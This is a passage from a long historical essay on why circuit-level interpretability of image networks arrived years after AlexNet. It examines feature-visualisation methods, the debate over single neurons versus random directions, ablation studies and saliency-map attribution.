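In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and were, as far as they knew, the first to do so. Their regulariser, λ‖x‖², is a constant times the sum of the squared pixel values, and it discourages extreme values. They optimised images only for the output neurons, each of which stands for a category, such as "ostrich", that was already known from the training labels. The images therefore showed what the network associated with each category, but not what the hidden neurons detected.

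The same paper, which also introduced a kind of saliency map, showed that the deconvolutional network is almost the same as a gradient, differing only at the ReLU steps. A gradient becomes zero wherever the neuron was inactive in the forward pass, whereas Zeiler and Fergus set a value to zero if it is negative in the backward pass. The two lines of work arrived at nearly the same mathematics within a few weeks of each other.

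### Why the images came out as noise

Without a good regulariser, activation maximisation produces an image that strongly activates the neuron but looks like static. The optimisation can adjust each of the 154,587 numbers in a 227x227 colour image. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues call the results a collection of "hacks": extreme pixel values, regular high-frequency patterns (fine patterns in which brightness changes from one pixel to the next) and repeated fragments of objects with no overall structure.

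*Feature Visualization* says that the origin of the patterns is not fully understood, but attributes many of them to layers that skip pixels. Suppose a grid of three weights, all equal to 1, moves along a row of seven pixels two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are each covered twice and the others once, so the gradient of the total output is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. Each step up the gradient therefore brightens pixels 3 and 5 twice as much as their neighbours, which produces stripes even though the weights are all equal. In two dimensions, and over several layers, the stripes become checkerboards.

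Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested another cause. In the first layer, the five neurons that detect the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five that detect the finest averaged 5.4. For both groups to influence a neuron in the next layer equally, its weights from the fine detectors must be about 17 times as large. A small change in fine detail then has a much greater effect than the same change in a broad shape, so the optimisation adds fine detail.

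The two explanations are compatible. In both, the noise comes from how the network processes pixels and is weak evidence of what the neuron detects in photographs.

### The images improve, 2014 to 2016

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, were working on a different problem. They tried to reconstruct a photograph from the activations it had caused in one layer, by searching for an image x that minimises

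‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x)

where Φ(x₀) stands for the activations caused by the original photograph x₀. They found that several layers keep enough information for a photographically accurate reconstruction. This did not help to name neurons, because the method deals with a whole layer at once. But their regulariser, which they had introduced in 2014, did help. It is called total variation and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. If the penalty is the sum of squared differences, a row of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 costs 4, while a smooth row of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 costs only 0.25.

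In June 2015, Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring, which has a similar effect, with three other corrections. One shrinks all pixel values a little at each step, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate. The other two set pixels to zero, one if they are faint and the other if they contribute little to the activation, because otherwise the background fills with patterns that each add slightly to the total. The team tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other.

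They released the software and an image for every neuron in the five convolutional layers of a network nearly identical to AlexNet. The program also displayed the photographs that activated each neuron most, deconvolutional images, and live activations from a webcam. By moving in front of the camera, the researchers found detectors for faces, shoulders and text, even though ImageNet has no category for faces or text. One neuron in the fifth layer responded to both dogs' faces and flowers. None of its top nine photographs contained flowers, but the optimised images partly showed them, so someone who looked only at the photographs would have mislabelled the neuron.

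In the same month, Mordvintsev and colleagues published the images that became known as DeepDream. They started with a photograph and repeatedly strengthened whatever a whole layer, rather than a single neuron, detected in it, until clouds turned into birds. They also generated images for categories and found that a network's dumbbells came with an arm attached, presumably because it had rarely or never seen a dumbbell without one. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published code two weeks later in *DeepDream*. Amplifying a layer cannot identify its individual neurons, so DeepDream itself contributed little to naming them, but one of its techniques and the published code did help.

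The technique, called jitter, moves the image by a random number of pixels before each step. In the seven-pixel example, a shift of one pixel changes which pixels the grid covers twice, so the stripes average out over many steps. A curve survives because it excites a curve detector almost as much after a small shift. Jitter suppresses patterns that depend on exact alignment with the network's grids, which makes it more selective than blurring. Blurring removes fine detail of every kind, including the sharp edges that many neurons detect.

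Another approach was to let a second network learn what natural images look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. They optimised this list, y, instead of the pixels, by maximising

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Every image the generator can produce is fairly realistic, so the results looked almost like photographs, but they were less useful for naming neurons than they looked. The images were worse when the team applied the generator to networks designed differently from the one used to train it, such as GoogLeNet, and the generator rendered faces badly. *Feature Visualization* also notes that it can be hard to tell whether a detail comes from the neuron or from the generator.

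A single image can also mislead because it shows only one of the things that excite a neuron. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) addressed this by sorting training photographs into groups and starting the optimisation from the average of each group. Olah and his co-authors later judged that this method had only limited success.

### The 2017 images

*Feature Visualization* combined jitter with two other improvements. One is a Fourier parametrisation, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, instead of a set of pixels. The optimisation adjusts the strength of each wave. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, and the paper scaled the waves to match, so a step of the same size changes broad shapes a lot and fine detail only a little. It made a similar adjustment for colours, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and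 fall together.

The Fourier parametrisation, unlike blurring, still allows fine detail if the gradient keeps pushing towards it, as it should for a neuron that detects fur. In principle the best possible image stays the same, but the optimisation takes a different route and usually ends at a more natural image. "Feature Visualization" leaves open how much of the improvement came from speed alone.

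The other improvement is a diversity term, which Mordvintsev had originally introduced. The program optimises several images of the same neuron together and penalises them for resembling one another. To measure resemblance, it first computes how strongly each pair of neurons i and j in a layer are active in the same places:

G(i, j) = Σ a(i, p) × a(j, p), summed over all positions p

Each image then has a table of these values. The penalty is the cosine similarity between the tables, which is highest when their values are in the same proportions.

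Neuron 143 in layer 4a shows why this matters for circuits. Its ordinary image contains two eyes and downward curves, so it looks like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves. Photographs confirmed that the neuron mostly detects fur texture. A researcher who relied on the first image would have looked for eye detectors among the neuron's inputs and misread the weights. Because the diversity term pushes the images to differ, it can also add unrelated objects, so researchers still have to check the images against photographs.

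The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every neuron from layer 3a to layer 5b. It identifies wheel detectors in 4c and dog snouts in 4d, but describes most images in the last layer as nonsensical collages. Even with the best tool of 2017, researchers could not name what some of the neurons detected.

The same images soon appeared in diagrams of what the network does. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan used them to label activations, and Voss and colleagues acknowledge that many of their methods for visualizing weights come from that article. For instance, the article showed one image for the combined activations at each position in a photograph, and the picture of the car neuron, with windows above wheels, does the same for the weights at each position in a grid.

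Activation atlases followed in March 2019. To make one, the team collected InceptionV1's activations on a million images, placed similar activations close together on a map, and generated an image for each region (Carter 2019). Unlike images of individual neurons, an atlas shows which combinations of neurons commonly occur. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges that it can include only combinations that occur in the sampled images. The atlas helped the team predict mistakes, for example that adding a picture of a baseball could change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". But an atlas contains no weights, and Olah had already started trying to explain neurons by their weights when atlases came out.

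### Which steps depended on earlier ones

If the work was serial, each method should have needed the one before it. Only some of them did.

| Step | What it needed | Could it have come sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolutional images, 2013 | A trained network like AlexNet, and a technique from 2011 | Hardly, as it appeared a year after AlexNet |
| Category images, 2013 | Activation maximisation from 2009, and a trained network | By about a year |
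| Total variation and blurring, 2014–15 | Activation maximisation or inversion | Yes |
| Jitter, 2015 | Activation maximisation | Yes |
| Generator networks, 2016 | Image generators that researchers had only recently learned to train | Not by much |
| Fourier parametrisation, 2017 | Activation maximisation | Yes, though it grew out of a finding from 2016 |
| Weight diagrams for circuits, 2018–20 | Reliable names for the neurons at both ends | Disputed |
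| Activation atlases, 2019 | Good images for combinations of neurons | Not needed for circuits |

Jitter is a random shift, and anyone who had activation maximisation could have tried it. The Fourier parametrisation uses old mathematics, and in 2009 Erhan and colleagues had trained some of their networks on whitened image patches, which are rescaled in a similar way. The idea came from Mordvintsev, who noticed in 2016 that evening out the frequencies in the gradient greatly improved the images. Olah then recognised this as optimisation in a different set of coordinates. Developing the idea took insight and experimentation, but it did not depend on any other method on the list.

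Generator networks are the clearest case of a step that had to wait for outside progress, but the Circuits team did not need them. The images in *Feature Visualization* came mainly from the Fourier parametrisation and random transformations such as jitter. These improvements mattered most for circuits, and they could have come earlier. This counts against a strict version of the methods view, which holds that the necessary techniques could not have existed much before 2017. It does not count against a weaker version, which holds only that nobody could name enough neurons until the techniques existed, whatever the reason they were missing.

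### A method older than AlexNet

The dates are a problem even for the weaker version. Activation maximisation appeared in June 2009, more than three years before AlexNet. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, from Stanford, applies it to a variant of convolutional networks that researchers there described in 2010. Since the method was available before AlexNet, it is hard to see how waiting for it could explain any of the delay.

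A defender of the methods view can reply that the early images were too poor for anyone to name neurons reliably from them. The evidence supports this up to June 2015, about two years and eight months after AlexNet. The 2009 method already had trouble with images of 400 pixels, and AlexNet's images have more than 50,000. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues produced images only for neurons whose meaning they already knew, and Yosinski and colleagues describe even those as only "slightly discernible".

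After that, the view is less convincing. From June 2015, anyone could download images of every convolutional neuron in a close copy of AlexNet and compare them with photographs, and Yosinski and his colleagues named detectors for wheels, faces and text in the later layers. Many names would have been wrong, as with the supposed dog's head in layer 4a, but researchers did not need a complete set of correct names to try to explain one small circuit. AlexNet might, however, have been a harder case than InceptionV1, whose neurons Olah and Satyanarayan found unusually meaningful.

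The methods view is weakest for the curve-detector circuit, which is also the one best supported by evidence. A researcher can identify curve detectors without any optimised images. Olah and colleagues point out that their tests with photographs, drawn curves and rotation are classic methods from neuroscience, and researchers could have used all of them in 2012. Good optimised images made more difference for heads and cars, since it is hard to tell from photographs of dogs whether a neuron detects heads or snouts.

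Researchers did not always have to name a neuron before reading its weights. Erhan and colleagues describe a technique that Lee and colleagues published in 2008. To picture a neuron in the second layer, Lee and colleagues took the first-layer grids most strongly connected to it, multiplied each by the weight of its connection and added them up. For instance, strong weights from a vertical edge and a horizontal edge would produce a corner, and they did find corner detectors this way. In 2009, they extended the technique to the third layer. With this technique, a researcher can start with the pixels and work upwards, naming neurons from their weights.

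Erhan and colleagues objected that the technique ignores weak connections and skips the non-linear steps between layers. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that their own method of multiplying weights has both limitations, but the Circuits team still used it to find the curve circuit. The comparison is limited because Lee's networks were small and the researchers had forced most of their neurons to be inactive at any one time, which probably made the weights easier to read. Still, the comparison shows that people knew how to interpret some hidden weights before AlexNet.

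Naming features correctly may not be enough to make the weights between them readable. Researchers later developed ways to find features spread over many neurons in language models, which should have made those weights readable. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) report in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the weights are still hard to use. When features share neurons, some of the weights between them are a side effect of the sharing and don't reflect any useful computation. They consider this a central obstacle to describing how a whole model works. In 2020, partly through luck in the choice of network and layers, the Circuits team could mostly work with single neurons, especially in the early layers, so naming the neurons did make many weights readable.

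The dates around 2017 fit the methods view better. *Feature Visualization* appeared in November 2017, and Olah made the first attempts to explain neurons by their weights the following year. But he had co-written the article, so the quick succession might reflect one person's interests as much as the quality of the images. The article's conclusion lists what remained to be understood: how neurons interact, which units are most meaningful, and how to show every facet of a feature. Interaction here meant how neurons jointly represent an image, and the article did not propose reading the weights between layers. Olah and colleagues recall that they expected to find "something quite messy" when they began to look at circuits. Other researchers might have expected the same and not looked, however good the images became.

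## The view that doubt about single neurons set the pace

Published work supported the expectation of a mess. In December 2013, a month after Zeiler and Fergus released their pictures of what excites individual neurons, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Fergus co-wrote the paper, as did Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, and Dumitru Erhan, who had helped develop activation maximisation. A researcher who accepted this result had little reason to trace the connections from one neuron to the next, however good the tools for naming neurons became.

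On this view, the main obstacle was conceptual. The view combines Olah's point that neurons have to be understood before weights with Olah and colleagues' account of a research community divided over single neurons. The claim that this division delayed work on circuits is an inference, and it depends on when the doubts arose and whom they affected.

### Random mixtures of neurons

Szegedy and colleagues compared two ways of choosing images. For a single neuron, they picked the images that activated it most. For a random direction, they gave every neuron in the layer a random weight and picked the images with the highest value of

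v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations and v₁ to vₙ are the random weights. They tried this on a network trained on handwritten digits and on AlexNet. Both methods produced sets of images that had something in common. In the digit network, for example, one neuron favoured diagonal strokes and one random direction favoured a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning seemed to lie in the layer's activations as a whole and not in individual neurons.

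This is a problem for circuits because the stored weights connect neurons, not mixtures of neurons. In an invented example, neuron A detects lamps, neuron B detects beds, and a neuron in the next layer computes 2A − B. A researcher could describe the same layer with two mixtures, M = 0.71(A + B) and N = 0.71(B − A). The later neuron then computes 0.71M − 2.12N, which gives the same output for every image. If M and N are as meaningful as A and B, the weights 2 and −1 are one of infinitely many equally good descriptions, and there is no particular reason to look for an algorithm in them.

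The evidence was weak, however. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no score. They also looked only at the strongest responses, which can make a mixture of neurons seem purer than it is. Suppose neuron A outputs 10 for lamps, neuron B outputs 6 for beds, and both output 0 for everything else. A mixture that weights each neuron by 0.7 outputs 7 for lamps and 4.2 for beds, so its top images all show lamps even though it also responds to beds.

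### Object detectors in a network that recognises places

A year later, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) published evidence for the other side in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They studied a network with AlexNet's design, trained on 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The labels named no objects, so object detectors could form only if they helped the network recognise places.

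In one experiment, the researchers removed objects from photographs one at a time, starting with those that mattered least, until the network got the place wrong. The bed was still there in 87% of the bedrooms. They also collected the 60 images that activated each neuron most and showed the relevant regions to paid workers online, who named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. In each layer, around 60% of the neurons had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Of the 256 neurons at the end of the convolutional layers, 141 detected objects, including 15 for buildings and six for lamps. The number of neurons that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling places apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

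This did not refute Szegedy and colleagues, because the workers saw no random mixtures for comparison. Some neurons also fit no single label. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* described some near the output that responded to a mix of things, such as a yellow dog and a bathtub, and acknowledged how little researchers knew about what these neurons do.

### Network dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers' judgement with a score. The method treats each neuron as if it were a program for outlining one kind of thing in photographs, and the score measures how well its outlines match the ones people have drawn.

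The human outlines came from Broden, a dataset that the researchers assembled from five existing collections. It has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but those for scenes and textures apply to whole images. (The categories add up to 1,376 labels, though Bau and colleagues describe 1,197 tests per neuron.) The procedure for one neuron is:

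1. Run every image in Broden through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the labelled image, and fill in the gaps by interpolating between neighbouring values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. For each concept, count the marked pixels that also carry the concept's label (the intersection) and the pixels that have either a mark or the label or both (the union).
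6. Add up both counts over all the images and divide the total intersection by the total union.

The result is called intersection over union. Suppose two images contain lamps. In the first, the neuron marks 60 pixels, the lamp covers 50, and 30 pixels belong to both, so the union is 60 + 50 − 30 = 80. In the second, the neuron marks 40 pixels, none of them on the 30-pixel lamp, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 70. The neuron's score for "lamp" is (30 + 0) / (80 + 70) = 0.2.

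Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04, a threshold that is low but well above chance. A neuron that marks 100 pixels needs to share only eight of them with a lamp of 100 pixels, since eight shared pixels out of 192 in total is just over 0.04. If a concept covers 0.5% of all pixels and a neuron marks 0.5% at random, the expected score is about 0.0025. They also found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

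Human raters checked the labels. For the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden had too few labels for simple patterns. None of its six categories covers shapes, so the curve detectors that the Circuits team later studied would probably have had no matching label.

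Bau and colleagues used the method to test the claim about random mixtures, which they called the "default assumption". In an AlexNet trained on places, they replaced the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures formed a rotation, as M and N do in the example above, so they preserved all the information. A network that reverses the rotation before the next layer gives exactly the same answers as the original. If neurons were no more meaningful than mixtures, the number of concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. When the researchers rotated the layer only part of the way, larger rotations left fewer detectors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, reports a significant drop in both networks tested.

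By April 2017, there was good evidence that individual neurons were special. This didn't mean every neuron had a clear meaning or every feature had its own neuron. Researchers later came to prefer directions to neurons, mainly because so many neurons respond to unrelated things, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains. Szegedy and colleagues were therefore right that features need not coincide with neurons, but the directions that matter are specific ones that researchers have to find, rather than random ones.

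### Switching neurons off

A neuron might match a concept even if the network makes little use of it. In March 2018, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They used a network trained on handwritten digits, another trained on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten categories), and a third trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they calculated its class selectivity:

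(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the category that excites it most, and μ₂ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 8 for ostriches and 2 for everything else scores 6/10 = 0.6. The team then fixed each neuron's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

If selective neurons were the most important, removing them should have caused the most damage. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, selective neurons mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or optimising images for single neurons, such as by activation maximisation, "may be misleading".

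Three months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also looked at each category separately. In an AlexNet trained on places, removing a neuron that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy barely changed because it averages 365 categories, so a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers it by only 0.06. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

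The worst-hit of 365 categories may look bad partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images in each. As a control, the team removed random directions instead of neurons, and this did less damage to the worst-hit category.

Neither study settles the question for features such as curves. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for categories, and they note that their result might not extend to features. A curve detector responds to clocks, cups and many other things, so it has low class selectivity even if it detects curves perfectly and the network depends on it. Early layers contain many neurons of this kind, which may be why most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from those layers. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on ablation could explain the conflicting results in this literature. Ablation can show what a trained network depends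 on, but not whether the network needed to learn selective neurons to perform well.

### Texture and invisible patterns

Two other sceptical studies tested networks' answers rather than individual neurons. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two, they went by shape 95.9% of the time. GoogLeNet, the network that the Circuits team studied, went by texture 68.8% of the time, AlexNet 57.1% and the newer ResNet-50 77.9%. This made it more plausible that a supposed dog-head detector was responding to fur. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings went by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the original. The preference for texture therefore came largely from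 the training pictures rather than the network's design.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, later found flaws in the test. The conflicting texture covered the background as well as the object, and people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the pictures into a 3x3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6x6 grid, which also destroys local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Eyes and wheels are local shapes, so this result, which nobody had in 2018, fits the Circuits account better than the view that networks mostly detect texture.

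Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, raised a deeper problem. It starts from another discovery in the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who made AlexNet classify photographs as ostriches by changing them almost imperceptibly. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

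average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust if this remains true after an adversary has changed each image slightly to make y × f(x) as low as possible. If a feature averages 3 and the adversary can lower it by 2, it is robust. A feature that averages 0.5 is useful but not robust against the same adversary, because its average drops to −1.5.

To test whether networks learn from non-robust features, the team altered each training picture imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a randomly chosen category. They then labelled the picture with that category, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Most of the labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, all pictures from one category received the same wrong label, so a network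 that learned from their visible content would misclassify normal pictures. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A circuit made of wheels and windows would then be at best a partial explanation, though a network can use both visible features and these patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones and may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed how a computer had labelled strange images and did much better than chance, which suggests that people can see some of what networks respond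 to. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to visible curves but are also sensitive to barely visible changes in them.

### No agreed way to decide

These studies could not settle the dispute, partly because they used different tests of whether a neuron means something. A curve detector would pass some of the tests and fail others.

| Study | Test | Likely result for a curve detector |
|---|---|---|
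| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Do its top images look alike, and more so than those of a random mixture? | They look alike, but so might those of a mixture |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2014 | Can people name a common theme? | Yes |
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Does it match regions that people have labelled? | No, for lack of a label |
| Morcos and colleagues, 2018 | Does it prefer one category, and does removing it do damage? | No clear preference, but possibly a lot of damage |
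| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | Does removing it harm particular categories? | Unclear, since many categories contain curves |

Olah and colleagues compare this situation to what Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, called the pre-paradigm stage of a field. Kuhn defined paradigms as recognised achievements that "provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners" (quoted in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, 2024). He wrote that the pre-paradigm stage has "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution" (quoted in *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?*, 2025). He thought these debates did more to define rival schools than to produce agreement.

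In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues write that interpretability had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. People lacked clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object. Much of the disagreement never appeared in print, but the team had the impression that many people believed networks understood only texture.

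Machine learning researchers tended to want to judge results with a benchmark that scores interpretability methods, while researchers who study how people use computers tended to want experiments with users. Both would show whether a method is useful, but not necessarily whether the claims researchers make with it about a network are true. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, and making claims that an experiment could prove false. Such claims are hard to formulate for a whole network but easier for a small circuit, where researchers can test them by editing the weights.

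Neuroscientists have long had to decide what a cell in the visual system responds to, so neuroscience was the natural field to borrow from. Olah remarks in his slides that machine learning has no tradition of evaluating such claims, so disagreement is unsurprising. The team believed that its seven arguments for curve detectors met the standards of neuroscience. It also took advice from neuroscientists. In 2019, Brian Wandell criticised the team for not using tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the image varies, and stressed that it was important to study families of neurons. Olah and colleagues thought his advice made the work much stronger.

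### Did the dispute delay the work or prompt it?

There is some evidence for a delay. If Bau and colleagues were right that people in 2017 still assumed by default that neurons had no special status over random mixtures of neurons, many people had a reason not to look at weights for more than three years. *Zoom In* also includes a historical parallel. Microscopes existed for around fifty years before they became important scientific instruments, which changed when Robert Hooke published drawings of what they revealed. Olah and colleagues tell this story to reassure researchers who worry that others don't take interpretability seriously. They don't use it to explain why circuits took so long, but it would fit a delay caused by doubt.

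The dates fit this view less well. Most of the delay falls between 2012 and 2018, but of the main sceptical papers, only the one by Szegedy and colleagues appeared before 2018. The others came out between March 2018 and May 2019, around or after the time Olah began to explain neurons by their weights. Unpublished doubts may have been widespread before then, but the testimony about them dates from 2020, and the team itself describes it as anecdotal.

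Researchers also did not have to resolve the dispute before they could trace a circuit. In September 2020, six months after *Zoom In*, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) concluded that a systematic study of single neurons can reveal how a network works. A month later, Meta AI (2020), then part of Facebook, cautioned against treating single neurons as the key to understanding networks. The field has not agreed on standards either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and finds that none meets all three criteria.

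The dispute also gave the Circuits team a reason to do the work. They said they wrote their detailed 2020 study of the curve detectors because researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features, and they hoped to persuade sceptics that at least these detectors were real. Olah had already engaged with the sceptical literature in detail. Ilyas and colleagues thank him and several others for replicating and extending their experiments in a discussion that Distill published in 2019. Three of the seven arguments for curve detectors are based on the weights, so tracing circuits was a way to answer the sceptics.

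Doubt may have lengthened the last stage, from Olah's first attempts in 2018 to publication in 2020. The team expected to need a week to understand the curve family and spent months on it, partly to build a case that would convince sceptics. But they also say they kept finding more to explore.

The strongest objection to this view is that researchers who believed single neurons were meaningful did not trace circuits either. By the end of 2014, Zhou and colleagues had named more than a hundred object detectors in one layer. By 2017, some of the same people had shown that single neurons were far more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons. In their 2018 reply to Morcos and colleagues, they added up the absolute values of each neuron's weights to predict how much damage its removal would do, but they did not look at which earlier neurons those weights connected it to.

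## The view that research effort went to a different question

Zhou, Bau and their colleagues may have stopped short of circuits because they were looking for something else. Olah asked in his 2020 slides whether people can reverse engineer neural networks, and said that this "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". He did not link this to any delay, but much of the best-known work of the period was about why a network gave a certain answer for a certain image. Researchers call this problem attribution, because a solution divides responsibility for the output among the parts of the input, usually as a saliency map.

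If most of the effort went to attribution, work on circuits could have come late even if researchers had good tools and no doubts about single neurons. This explanation holds only if studying attribution was a poor way to learn about circuits and at least some of the people who did so would probably have studied circuits otherwise.

### The gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues published the simplest of these methods in December 2013, in the same paper as their class images. They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on S, the score that the network gives to a category. If the score were linear, such as S = 3x₁ + x₂, its weights would give the ranking. A convolutional network isn't linear, but for images very close to a particular image I₀ it behaves almost as if it were:

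S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The saliency map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel. A colour pixel has three values of w, and the map shows the largest absolute value of the three.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and the network computes S = 3 × ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + x₂. If x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 0.4, the score is 1.6. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, and brightening the second by the same amount raises it by 0.01, so the map is 3, 1. If x₁ is 0.3 instead, the ReLU outputs zero and a small change to the first pixel has no effect, so the map is 0, 1. Each map is correct for its image, but neither shows that the network applies a threshold of 0.5 to the first pixel. A researcher could find the threshold by comparing many images or by reading the weights.

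The calculation is fast because it takes a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues expected the salient pixels to coincide with the object, and they used the maps to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which a program has to name an object and draw a box around it. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on category labels, without any boxes.

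### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which gives much cleaner pictures by changing how values pass back through the ReLUs to the pixels. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that a value passes back through a neuron only if the neuron was active in the forward pass (the gradient's condition) and the value itself is positive (the deconvolutional network's condition).

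For example, three neurons might have activations of 4, 0 and 2, and receive values of 1, 3 and −2 from the layer above. The gradient passes on 1, 0 and −2; the deconvolutional network passes on 1, 3 and 0; and guided backpropagation passes on 1, 0 and 0.

The pictures look clean partly because the method discards every negative value. This makes it a bad guide to mechanism, since the curve circuit and the dog-head circuit both depend on inhibition. It is also a bad guide to why the network chose one label over another. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the pictures for the two categories were almost identical.

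### Heat maps from the last convolutional layer

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with neurons near the output instead of pixels. Their method, class activation mapping, needs a network that averages each neuron's activations over the whole image and then computes the category scores directly from those averages. The map for one category is

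M(p) = Σ w(k) × a(k, p), summed over all neurons k in the last convolutional layer

where a(k, p) is the activation of neuron k at position p and w(k) is the neuron's weight for the category. Apart from a constant factor, the values of M add up to the score, so the map divides the score exactly among positions. AlexNet has further layers before its output, and the team had to remove them and retrain the network.

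Grad-CAM avoids the retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced w(k) with the average gradient of the score:

α(k) = average of ∂S/∂a(k, p) over all positions p

The map is then ReLU(Σ α(k) × a(k, p)), where the ReLU removes regions that count against the category. The method works for any convolutional network, including ones that write captions or answer questions about pictures. The map is coarse (14x14 positions for AlexNet), so the team also multiplied it by the guided backpropagation picture to add detail and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

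Class activation maps come closer to circuits than pixel gradients do, because they use trained weights directly and because Zhou and Khosla had labeled many neurons in a similar layer a year earlier. But the formula adds the neurons' weighted outputs together, so the map doesn't show how much each neuron contributed. Suppose the weights for "car" are 2 from a wheel neuron and 1 from a window neuron. A position where the wheel neuron outputs 3 and the window neuron 0 gets a value of 6, and so does a position where the wheel neuron outputs 0 and the window neuron 6. Listing the products before adding them would reveal the last step of a circuit for cars, but not how the wheel neuron detects wheels.

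### LIME

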